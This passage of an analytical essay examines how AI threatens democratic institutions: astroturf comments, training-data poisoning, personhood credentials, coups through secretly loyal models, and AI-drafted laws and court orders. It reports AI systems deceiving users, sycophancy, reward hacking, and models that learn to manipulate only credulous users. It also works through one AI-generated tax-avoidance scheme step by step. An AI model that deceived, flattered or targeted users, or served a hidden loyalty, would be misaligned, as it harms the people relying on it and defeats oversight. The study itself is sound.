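Politicians can rely more on polls and town meetings, as Kreps and Kriner suggest. But polls cost money, and town meetings favour people who have free evenings and are comfortable speaking in public.

A recent case in California shows how hard it can be to establish what happened. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, several said they had never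 written or authorised the messages. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers have asked the attorney general to investigate.

These denials are good evidence that some of the comments were false, but we can't tell from them how many. The role of AI is also uncertain. Planning Magazine says only that AI "may have helped generate" the emails, and a platform can use AI to write messages or merely to help organise them. If one board member had switched sides, the vote would have been a tie, so the comments could have affected the result, but this doesn't show that they did.

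Some floods of articles may be aimed at software rather than people. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which repeats its articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. They infer that the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects training data for language models. If this works, a voter who has never seen one of these sites could still get its claims from a chatbot. The sites' design is reasonable evidence of this purpose, but it gives little indication of how much of the material affects what models say.

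### When real things look fake

Suppose a reader knows that half the comments on a forum come from fake accounts, but can't tell which half. She should give each comment about half the weight she otherwise would, so the genuine commenters lose influence through no fault of their own.

The same doubt can help someone who has been caught. If a real recording shows a politician taking a bribe, he can say that AI produced it. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. He may only need to give his supporters an excuse to disbelieve the recording. The excuse should be weaker if there are also witnesses or bank records, so the dividend is probably largest when the recording is the only evidence.

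Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome the exposure of their fake accounts, because it also makes people suspicious of real ones. Others may then dismiss a person with unpopular opinions as a bot. This makes it awkward to warn the public. Identifying particular accounts helps people judge what they read, but a general warning that anything might be fake also makes it easier to dismiss what is true.

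It is hard to say how much of the public's distrust is due to AI, because trust in the media, science and government had already fallen sharply, for reasons that include social media and the conduct of politicians. People may also react to fakes in ways that are partly healthy. They may move to small private groups, where discussion can be better but they meet fewer people who disagree with them. They may also rely more on established newspapers and famous people, which would reward careful reporting but make ordinary citizens less likely to be heard.

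Platforms have mixed incentives to act against fake accounts. The accounts raise the engagement figures that platforms depend on for revenue, but platforms will lose money if fakes drive real users away. Schroeder and colleagues expect companies to keep fakes at a tolerable level rather than eliminate them.

### Proving that you are a person

Instead of trying to identify AI accounts, a website could ask people to prove that they are human. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way of doing this without revealing who anyone is. For a woman who wants to join a political forum, it would work roughly like this:

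1. She goes to an issuer, such as a state government, and shows that she is a real person who has not already had a credential from that issuer. She might use a passport or appear in person.
2. The issuer gives her a digital credential, which she can keep on her phone.
3. The forum asks for proof that she has one. Her phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
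4. Her phone also creates a pseudonym for that forum. One way to do this is to put a secret number and the forum's name into a formula that always gives the same result for the same inputs but that nobody can practically run backwards.
5. If she tries to open a second account, the same pseudonym comes up and the forum can refuse. On a different website she has a different pseudonym, and the two sites can't match them, even if they cooperate with the issuer.
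6. From time to time she has to renew the credential, which limits the use of stolen ones.

The system relies on AI being unable to appear in person as a human being or break well-designed cryptography. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one controls who may speak. A person could therefore have more than one credential, but not an unlimited number. With five issuers and one account per credential, she could have five accounts on the forum, whereas a bot operator today might have thousands.

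The most obvious objection is that people will lend, sell or rent out their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a service lets people use a credential without limit. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. If each credential allows only one account, people who rent theirs out give up their own account, so the price should be higher.

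If each credential cost $20, the broadband campaign's 8.5 million comments would have cost $170 million instead of about $4 million. But a campaign of 20,000 comments, like the one in California, would cost $400,000, which an industry might well pay to defeat an expensive rule. So the credentials would probably work better against very large campaigns than against moderate ones. They also wouldn't stop a real person from verifying her account and then letting AI write everything on it.

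Another objection is that forums requiring a credential will exclude some people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees often have trouble getting one. Issuers could accept other evidence, but some people will still be shut out, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. If the credential is optional, people without one can still take part, but readers may start to treat them as probable bots.

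The cryptography partly answers the privacy objection by keeping the credential itself from linking a person's accounts, but websites can still track people through their browsers. A dishonest site could also trick users into uploading a passport by pretending that their credential needs renewing. Few people can check the mathematics, so a dissident may stay silent for fear that the system will expose her, even if it won't.

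Adler and colleagues come from many organisations, including OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive also co-founded the company behind World ID, a well-known proof-of-personhood system. Adler and colleagues say they do not endorse World ID or any other system. Schroeder and colleagues see promise in "proof-of-human" verification but say it is no panacea, because criminals can hijack verified accounts.

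The proposal also only partly addresses Dennett's worry. It shows that a person is behind an account, and a forum can suspend her and keep her from coming straight back. But nobody can sue her without knowing her name. More accountability would mean less anonymity, which some people need to speak safely. Requiring AI to disclose itself would instead put the burden on its operator, but this depends on operators obeying the rule.

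### Letting AI run the meeting

AI might also make public debate better. Enríquez and colleagues point out that good discussion among citizens doesn't scale. A citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people study an issue and make recommendations, typically has 50 to 200 members. A public consultation can have millions of participants, but they mostly state their views without replying to one another.

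They want AI to do some of the work of trained facilitators, such as translating, summarising thousands of comments and moderating abuse. They cite experiments on two uses of AI that don't require a counterfeit person. In one, a language model suggested politer or clearer wording to people arguing about politics. The conversations improved, and the participants' views on policy didn't shift. In the other, a model prompted people to explain the reasons for their opinions without giving them new information, and their positions became less extreme.

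A more ambitious idea is to have AI find common ground. Enríquez and colleagues cite the 2024 "Habermas Machine" study by Michael Henry Tessler and others as evidence that language models can identify areas of agreement. But they distinguish finding consensus among statements people have written from generating a new statement for people to accept, which they think could replace deliberation. The distinction may be unclear in practice, since even summarizing people's statements involves choosing whose words to use.

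As they acknowledge in their paper, the evidence shows that parts of the approach can work in carefully designed settings, but not that those parts already work reliably elsewhere. Summaries written by language models tend to underrepresent minority views, and they change with the order in which the comments arrive. A sycophantic model may make people more extreme by agreeing with them. People may also come to rely on AI to form their opinions, when the main benefit of deliberation is supposed to come from forming them with other people.

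An AI facilitator also gives fake people something new to attack. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies participants who hide instructions to the model in their comments to amplify one view or suppress another in the final statement. Fake participants could also distort the result by numbers alone. If the man with 50 fake villagers joined an AI-run discussion of the bypass, the model might accurately report that most participants supported it. Some deliberation platforms, including Pol.is, therefore verify people's identities but let them take part under pseudonyms.

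## Can AI weaken courts, agencies and legislatures from within?

AI can probably weaken courts, agencies and legislatures from within, even without changing voters' minds, although the damage documented so far is modest and mostly repairable. Lawyers have filed briefs that cite nonexistent cases, and at least two American judges have issued faulty orders that their staff drafted with AI. Two law professors argue that AI erodes the skill and judgment institutions depend on, and these events support part of their argument. Early evidence also suggests that language models can find loopholes in tax law. Two larger arguments, that states will stop needing their citizens and that a small group could seize power without soldiers, are still forecasts.

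### Skill, dissent and colleagues

Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, use "institution" for the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, and call courts and hospitals "organizations". Their premises are that institutions last because the people in them have expertise, can challenge decisions and share a purpose, and that AI, used as designed, weakens all three. An institution that can't adapt and that people no longer consider legitimate won't survive, so they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

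AI can weaken an office by eroding its staff's expertise. A new tax inspector learns by working through returns and asking a senior colleague about the odd ones. If software reads the returns, she gets less practice, and the colleague has less reason to pass on what he knows. Hartzog and Silbey argue that the office loses either way, because staff lose skill when the software is right and spend time on repairs when it is wrong. But the office may no longer need some of those skills. The loss matters when staff need the skill to check the software, as with the clinicians who became worse at detecting tumours unaided.

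Hartzog and Silbey's second mechanism is that AI cuts decision-making short. When an insurer's software decides which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that her costs have gone up. The software's developers have chosen the rule, and neither she nor the insurer's own staff can easily challenge it. The institution also loses people who might refuse to go along. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided not to report an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a system error.

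The third mechanism, isolation, has the weakest support. A survey cited for it asked about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. About half of the recipients came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative, capable or reliable, and 42% as less trustworthy. This shows that people resent being sent bad work, but not that AI dissolves an institution's common purpose.

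The argument is at its best on law. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a man who gets a demand for $100,000 in back taxes. When he contests it, officials tell him that a new AI system found the debt, that they don't know exactly how, and that the system is assumed to be unbiased and free of calculation errors. He can't answer a case that nobody can state, and his neighbour can't tell whether the same rule applies to her. But a human inspector who offered no reasons would be just as objectionable, and a court could throw out both demands. So the example supports a duty to give reasons, which would rule out some uses of AI and permit others. (A language model will readily write out reasons, but they may not be what produced the figure.)

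Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replies that Hartzog and Silbey seem to be comparing AI with institutions as they ought to work (Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reproduces the abstract of his reply). Many people who go to court can't afford a lawyer, so their alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help at all. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, thinks this is somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about institutions as social processes and not only about what they deliver. But he also suggests that AI may be "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire", because trust in institutions and respect for their hierarchies were already falling.

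I think Perlman's question is the right one to ask about any particular use of AI, and it makes the general claim that AI is a death sentence hard to defend. Hartzog and Silbey haven't softened that claim, which is still in the abstract as revised in June 2026. According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they also say that in most cases the harm comes from AI working exactly as intended, which makes it a structural risk.

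### A loophole, worked through

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, defines a hack as something that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), he applies the idea to law. A tax code is a little like software because it takes a year's finances and produces an amount owed, and it has bugs. Companies such as Google and Apple used a scheme called the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" to move profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax. The loophole came from how several countries' laws interacted.

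He argues that every large set of interacting rules has such gaps, and that finding them has so far taken scarce expertise, time and luck. AI could search faster and try combinations that wouldn't occur to a person, while legislatures can take years to change a law. In an invented example, if advisers find 10 loopholes a year and each stays open for three years, about 30 are open at any time. If AI helps them find 50 a year, about 150 are open, and the legislature would have to close each one in about seven months to get back to 30.

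In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models can devise tax schemes. They wrote out 36 known American schemes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to construct and verify. For each one, they gave two 2024 models only the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. An expert judged that 18 of the 72 resulting schemes worked. One, from OpenAI's o1-preview, appears to be new.

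That scheme uses a common trust fund, a pooled investment whose gains and losses count as its participants' own for tax purposes. It also uses a straddle, a pair of investments arranged so that one gains whatever the other loses. Suppose the taxpayer owns 80% of the fund, other investors own 20%, and each side of the straddle has moved by $1 million.

1. The fund sells the losing side. The taxpayer's share of the loss is $800,000.
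2. The other investors put in more money, which raises their share to 80% and lowers the taxpayer's to 20%.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side. The taxpayer's share of the gain is now only $200,000.

| | Taxpayer | Other investors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, first sale | –$800,000 | –$200,000 |
| Gain, second sale | +$200,000 | +$800,000 |
| Result for tax | –$600,000 | +$600,000 |

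The straddle broke even overall, yet the taxpayer can deduct a $600,000 loss from other income. Congress had restricted straddles to stop people from claiming the loss while they kept the winning side, but here the fund sells both sides within the year. The others have a matching gain to report, so presumably they would need to owe little or no tax.

The expert graded the schemes on the law in the prompt and on basic commercial sense, so a top grade doesn't mean a scheme would survive in court. American courts can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except to save tax. The models were also poor at spotting flawed schemes. The researchers altered one step in each known scheme so that it plainly failed, then asked newer models whether the result was at least arguable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 broken schemes, and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20.

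Schneier thought in 2021 that ambiguity would protect most laws for some time, because an AI system needs rules in a form that a computer can process. The trust fund scheme weakens that argument, since o1-preview worked directly from the legal text. It also casts some doubt on Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces anything truly original.

The best reply to Schneier is that tax authorities can run the same search for loopholes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 schemes to researchers at the US tax agency and published only five. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) describes a prototype that simulates taxpayers acting under a formal version of the law, to help policymakers spot avoidance schemes. The researchers found that language models were still not good enough at turning legal text into formal rules.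 According to *When AI Becomes the Hacker* (Schneier on Security), Schneier himself would like ethical hackers to help repair tax law and legislation.

Finding a loophole doesn't close it, though, and the people who profit from it may lobby to keep it. A tax agency can sometimes act quickly by itself. When Americans tried to get around a new cap on deductions by paying their 2018 property taxes in 2017, the IRS ruled before the year ended that most of these payments wouldn't count. Closing a loophole can take longer when only the legislature can act. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports Schneier's view that human systems change far more slowly than software companies can send out a fix. Checking a bill for loopholes before it passes would avoid that delay, and seems the most promising use of these tools.

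Schneier also distinguishes two ways AI might hack a system. Someone may tell it to look for loopholes, which may be misuse if the aim is to cheat the public. Or it may find a loophole while pursuing an ordinary goal. For example, a robot vacuum learned to drive backwards because its owner had rewarded it for not setting off its bumper sensors, which were all on the front. Schneier considers the second kind of hacking more dangerous, since a company that asked an AI for the lowest legal tax bill might never learn how the AI achieved it.

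### When a state no longer needs its people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over their societies with no coup and no sudden leap in AI's abilities. Their starting point is that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. A firm needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and a public that mostly obeys the law. People can therefore put pressure on these systems by striking, refusing to buy, emigrating or protesting, as well as by voting. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

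1. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and a firm that holds back loses business to one that doesn't.
2. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, so people have less to spend and withhold, and firms have less reason to make what they want.
3. The state gets more of its revenue from companies that run AI and less from people's wages. It also uses AI for administration and policing, so it needs fewer officials.
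4. AI produces more of the culture, and people turn to it for advice and company. Ideas can then spread because they suit these systems, even if they are bad for people.
5. Each change makes the others harder to reverse.

Much of the argument depends on the fifth step. People have often used one system to correct another, for example by voting for labour laws when employers treated them badly. But the companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that make replacing people seem normal, and a public that sees this as normal won't vote for limits. A government that depends on those companies for revenue and fears falling behind other countries has its own reasons not to impose any. No one has to want this outcome for it to happen, so it is close to a pure case of structural risk. Harari later gave a similar warning about incomprehensible bureaucracies, though his concern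 was people's understanding rather than their bargaining power.

Many states that live on oil revenue are autocracies, which fits the idea that a government is less accountable when it doesn't need to tax its people. But Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are strong at the start can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. This is only a partial test, though, because Norway still needs its people to staff the hospitals and the army.

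Norway's example also suggests the best reply, which is that dependence on people's labour is only one reason states serve them. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, because pensioners vote and most people think they deserve support. If citizens keep the vote, and the state taxes AI companies and shares out the proceeds, people could lose their jobs without losing power. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and moral sentiments are also exposed to the pressures in steps 3 and 4. I find it hard to say who is right, because the reply depends on democratic rights surviving without the economic leverage that helped people win them, and there is little history to show whether they would.

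The first step is also uncertain. The argument holds only if AI replaces most human work, rather than just changing it, and people fail to respond over what could be decades. Economists could watch for early signs, such as a fall in the share of national income that goes to wages or in the share of tax revenue that comes from taxes on wages. Both could have other causes, so they would be weak evidence on their own.

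### Soldiers who might refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow with tanks in the streets, but commanders and troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing and holding a country has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse, and warns that AI could eventually remove this protection by doing enough of their work to make their refusal unimportant.

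AI might weaken institutions from within in three ways. A head of government could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, so that the loyalty spreads unnoticed as armies and ministries adopt the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into other people's computers. The second way is specific to software because all copies of a model share the same weights. A plotter would need to corrupt the model only once, whereas any human officer he approached might report him.

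One objection is that a government can't occupy a capital with software. It would need large numbers of reliable military robots, and until it had them, human soldiers could still refuse orders. Most of the scenarios are therefore further off, though a plotter who controlled communications and administration might need fewer soldiers than before.

A better objection is that AI could strengthen the protection that human refusal now provides. Developers could train military and government systems to refuse plainly illegal orders, and these systems would have no pension or family to put at risk. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of powerful capabilities. But such rules might not cover cases like Petrov's. He had no clear rule for establishing that the warning was false, and relied on his own judgment that something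 about it was wrong.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of power that nobody plans. A coup using AI would be a form of misuse, because people would have to plot it. Both remain forecasts, since no government has yet replaced so many officials or soldiers with AI that it could ignore a mass refusal by the rest.

### One more social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell proposes that AI is a "social technology", a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, according to the Blavatnik School of Government (2026), where he lectured in May. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy are earlier examples. He thinks the debate between people who see AI as an ordinary technology like electricity and people who expect machine minds to replace us has missed this third possibility.

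A baker can learn from a price that wheat has become scarce without learning about the drought that caused it. A census form reduces a complicated household to a few boxes that an official can count. Prices and census forms leave a lot out, but by summarising what people know, they let people who will never meet coordinate. A language model similarly summarises an enormous amount of human writing. If Farrell is right, societies have dealt with summaries like this before, and the useful questions are who gains from the new ones, what they omit and how people can contest them.

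This comparison is a good corrective to the talk of death sentences. Bureaucracy also took decisions away from people who knew the individual case, and societies responded with appeals, freedom of information laws and ombudsmen. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because markets and bureaucracies did enormous harm before societies learned to restrain them, and in places they still do. It also doesn't refute the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, which is about what happens when people no longer do the work inside institutions. People have always done that work in markets and bureaucracies.

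Schneier has become more hopeful, or at least more even-handed, since his essay on hackers. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI increases the power of whoever uses it, which can include legislators with small staffs, citizens who want to follow what their representatives do, and courts with long backlogs. A local councillor with no researchers could have AI explain a 400-page budget before she votes. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces similar proposals, including using AI to make official language easier for the public to understand.

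AI may leave an institution worse off even if everyone can use it. Lawyers who draft faster with AI can file more lawsuits, so a court that uses AI to read faster may still have the same backlog, with machines now writing much of what both sides submit. Lobbyists can also have AI draft a hundred amendments, which a councillor then has her own AI summarise. Whether she benefits overall depends on how many people are lobbying her and how much better their systems are than hers, so there is no general answer.

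### Cases that never happened

The most visible damage so far is in courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. A language model generates likely text, so it can produce a convincing case name and page number for a case that doesn't exist.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found, or strongly implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it had more than 500 entries and was growing by several on a typical day. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves. This bears on Perlman's point about access to justice, because some of the people who most need help from AI are also hurt by it.

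The database's five hundred entries are few compared with the tens of millions of cases that American courts alone receive each year. The true number must be higher, because the database covers only what somebody noticed. Each entry also shows a court working as it should, since a judge or an opponent looked up a cited case and couldn't find it. The harm is the extra checking, and part of it falls on honest people, whose lawyers now have to confirm that each case the other side cites exists.

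Errors by judges are more worrying, because fewer people can correct them. In 2025, two federal judges, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, withdrew orders that contained serious mistakes, such as misquotations. They later told a Senate committee chairman that a clerk in one office and an intern in the other had used AI in drafting the orders, and that the drafts had gone out without the usual review. Lawyers in the cases caught the mistakes, but only after the orders had been issued.

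Some judges use AI openly. In a 2024 insurance case, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", and published the answer in a separate opinion suggesting that courts consider such tools. He wanted to know the word's ordinary meaning and left the decision to the judges. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) reports that others go further and would have language models decide whole cases and write the opinions. It argues that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

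Agencies have similar trouble. Hartzog and Silbey cite reports that Elsa, an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration, made up studies and misrepresented real ones. They also call the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, a textbook case of how AI rots institutions. It used AI to monitor federal employees and analyse data that agencies had deliberately kept apart. I think it is better evidence about the people in charge, who wanted to shrink agencies and would have done so without AI, though more slowly.

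This evidence supports the first of Hartzog and Silbey's mechanisms fairly well, because people did hand over work that they should have checked. It doesn't yet show that they have lost the ability to check it. That loss would take years to appear, and hardly anyone has measured it in courts or agencies.

### Water meters and a virtual minister

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it from a 49-word prompt. He said he had not told his colleagues earlier because they might have refused to consider the proposal.

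Councillors often vote on texts that other people, including lobbyists, have drafted, and they were free to read this one and reject it. The secrecy bothers me more. Councillors who know that an industry group wrote a bill can look for clauses that favour the industry, but if they don't know that a model wrote it, they have no reason to look for the mistakes that models make, such as citing a rule that doesn't exist.

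The United Arab Emirates announced a more ambitious plan in April 2025. It would use AI to draft laws, track the effects of existing ones and suggest amendments. Officials expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster. If it works, it would answer Schneier's complaint that governments close loopholes too slowly. But some of the delay in a democratic legislature comes from hearings and debate, where people affected by a bill find out about it and object. A government in a hurry may be tempted to shorten that stage too, although faster drafting doesn't require it. The UAE has no elected legislature with the power to block laws, so we won't learn much about this risk from its experience.

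In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that public tenders would be free of corruption. Diella had already been helping citizens use government services online. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human remained accountable, at least on paper.

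Perlman's question is useful here because Diella is being compared with human officials who may take bribes. A bribe can't tempt software, but somebody decides what the software looks for in a bid and which documents it sees. A person who can rig those choices could steer many contracts at once, behind a system that the public has been told is incorruptible. When Rama announced the appointment, his government gave no details of how people would oversee the system. Albania could make the case testable by publishing the criteria, the losing bids and the system's reasons. Without them, Diella is mainly evidence that a government finds it attractive to say that AI is in charge.

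### How far do officials defer?

All these arguments depend to some degree on people accepting what a machine recommends. Schneier describes a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a robot did a poor job of guiding people through a building. In a simulated emergency shortly afterwards, all 26 participants still followed it, and most did so even when it pointed them to a dark room with no clear exit. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when there is good reason to doubt it.

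The evidence on public officials is less alarming. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whatever its source. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern, possibly because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just made them alert to it.

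Hartzog and Silbey write that authorities in that scandal, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud. The scandal is probably the best real case for their argument, since the algorithm selected families for investigation and many of them had no effective way to contest the result. But officials also applied very harsh repayment rules, which ruined families over small errors. The courts accepted those rules for years, and a fairer algorithm would not have changed them.

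Officials can also ignore a machine's advice. In 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a statistical score of the risk that a defendant would flee or reoffend before trial. Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, found that judges frequently overruled the accompanying recommendation, and that a small initial rise in releases faded as they returned to their old habits.

These studies tested simple scores and predictions, not language models. A score of 7 out of 10 gives an official little argument to agree with, whereas a language model can write three pages of it in her department's style. Chatbots are good at persuading people by supplying facts, and those people rarely notice the false ones, so I expect officials to defer to a language model more than they did to a score. An agency could test this by inserting known errors into a sample of AI drafts, counting how many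 its staff catch, and repeating the exercise a year later to see whether they catch fewer.

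## Would a well-aligned AI still endanger democratic institutions?

A well-aligned AI could still endanger democratic institutions, because it pursues the aims of its designers or users, and those aims may be bad for everyone else.

Suppose a city is voting on a budget that would close an old swimming pool and spend the money on a flood wall. Few residents will read the accounts, so many ask an AI adviser whether the plan makes sense. This could go wrong in several ways, and better alignment would prevent only some of them.

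| What is wrong with the adviser | Would better alignment remove the problem? |
|---|---|
| A campaign has told it to mislead residents | Only if the adviser answers to someone other than the campaign |
| Training for users' approval has taught it to flatter | Mostly, if its maker wants it to be candid |
| It pursues an aim that nobody gave it | Yes, by definition |
| It is honest, but every resident's adviser runs on the same slanted model | Only partly |

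### Aligned to whom?

Suppose a campaign to save the pool runs an AI adviser and tells it to say that engineers consider the wall useless, which no engineer has said. An adviser that obeys is aligned with the campaign, and a model that follows instructions more reliably will mislead residents more reliably. If the company that made the model has trained it not to deceive users, even when a customer tells it to, the campaign will need a different model. It may find one easily, since some openly available models will follow the instruction.

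So it matters whom the adviser is aligned to, and each obvious answer has problems. An adviser that does whatever its user wants might write the council 50 letters from neighbours the user invented. One that serves its owner will be only as fair as the owner. The law rules out some abuses, such as fraud, but American law protects much false political speech, and a law-abiding adviser would refuse to help critics in a country that jails them. Serving the public is also difficult, because the public disagrees about whether to choose the pool or the flood wall, which is why the city is holding a vote. An adviser that quietly steered everyone towards the flood wall for the common good would have made the decision for them.

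A reasonable compromise is an AI adviser that helps its user, leaves the decision to her, and deceives no one. Someone still has to write and interpret those limits, and at present AI companies mostly do.

### Why a false reply can score best

An AI adviser can also mislead people without anyone wanting it to. Suppose its maker trains it on users' ratings, which makes it more likely to give replies that get a thumbs-up. A resident asks whether the council has to close the pool. If the adviser honestly explains the costs and admits that the case for closing is debatable, 60% of people like her would give the reply a thumbs-up.

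Another possible reply congratulates her on her suspicions and says that the council has hidden enough money to pay for both projects. This is false. Of the people who believe it, 95% approve, and of those who don't, 10% do. If 70% believe it, the expected approval is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695,

or about 70%. Training that maximises approval will therefore favour the false reply, and would do so as long as more than about 59% of people believed it.

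The false reply gets the higher rating because it changes the belief the resident uses to judge it. Her rating then partly measures how well the reply misled her. Unlike simple sycophancy, which repeats an opinion the user already holds, this reply creates the opinion that leads her to approve of it.

Most people may be harder to fool. Suppose 2% of residents are credulous and have a 90% chance of believing the story, while everyone else has a 20% chance. The approval rates stay the same.

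| What the adviser does | Approvals per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the honest reply | 600 |
| Tells everyone the false story | 282 |
| Tells only the credulous 2% the false story | 605 |

Targeting credulous residents gains only five approvals, but it is still the best policy by this measure. It is also the hardest to notice, because 98% of residents get honest advice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this kind of targeting in experiments for *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small Meta model that already behaved safely and repeatedly trained it on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing its users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket and the booking software failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the model learned to claim that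 the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

The researchers then made only some of the users exploitable, in conversations that resembled therapy. Even when just 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while giving the rest suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change, and filtering the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This suggests that asking a manipulative adviser to explain itself wouldn't reveal much, though it isn't good evidence of intent, since the written reasons may not be what produced the answer.

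The largest model in these experiments had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour in some situations. The results therefore show what training can do when such users exist, but not how common such users are.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the chatbot's main model at the time. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback and says that about 500 million people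 were using ChatGPT each week.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before a launch. It released the update because users in a small trial seemed to like it, which meant relying on the same kind of approval that the model had partly been trained to win.

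This is the company's own early explanation, and it doesn't establish how much each change contributed. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the update was misaligned by the company's own standard. Better alignment would have prevented it, but would not help if a company decided that flattery was good for business and deliberately trained for it.

### How much harm does flattery do?

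People seem to like some flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models on average said they were not in 51% of cases. The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with participants who got a franker chatbot, those who got a sycophantic one came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet rated its replies 9% higher in quality. Cheng and colleagues published the research in Science in 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and concluded that users' preferences give companies a perverse incentive to keep sycophancy.

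There is some evidence that this extends to politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Rathje and colleagues, describes experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the ones that disagreed highly biased, so the city's residents might well regard a flattering adviser as neutral.

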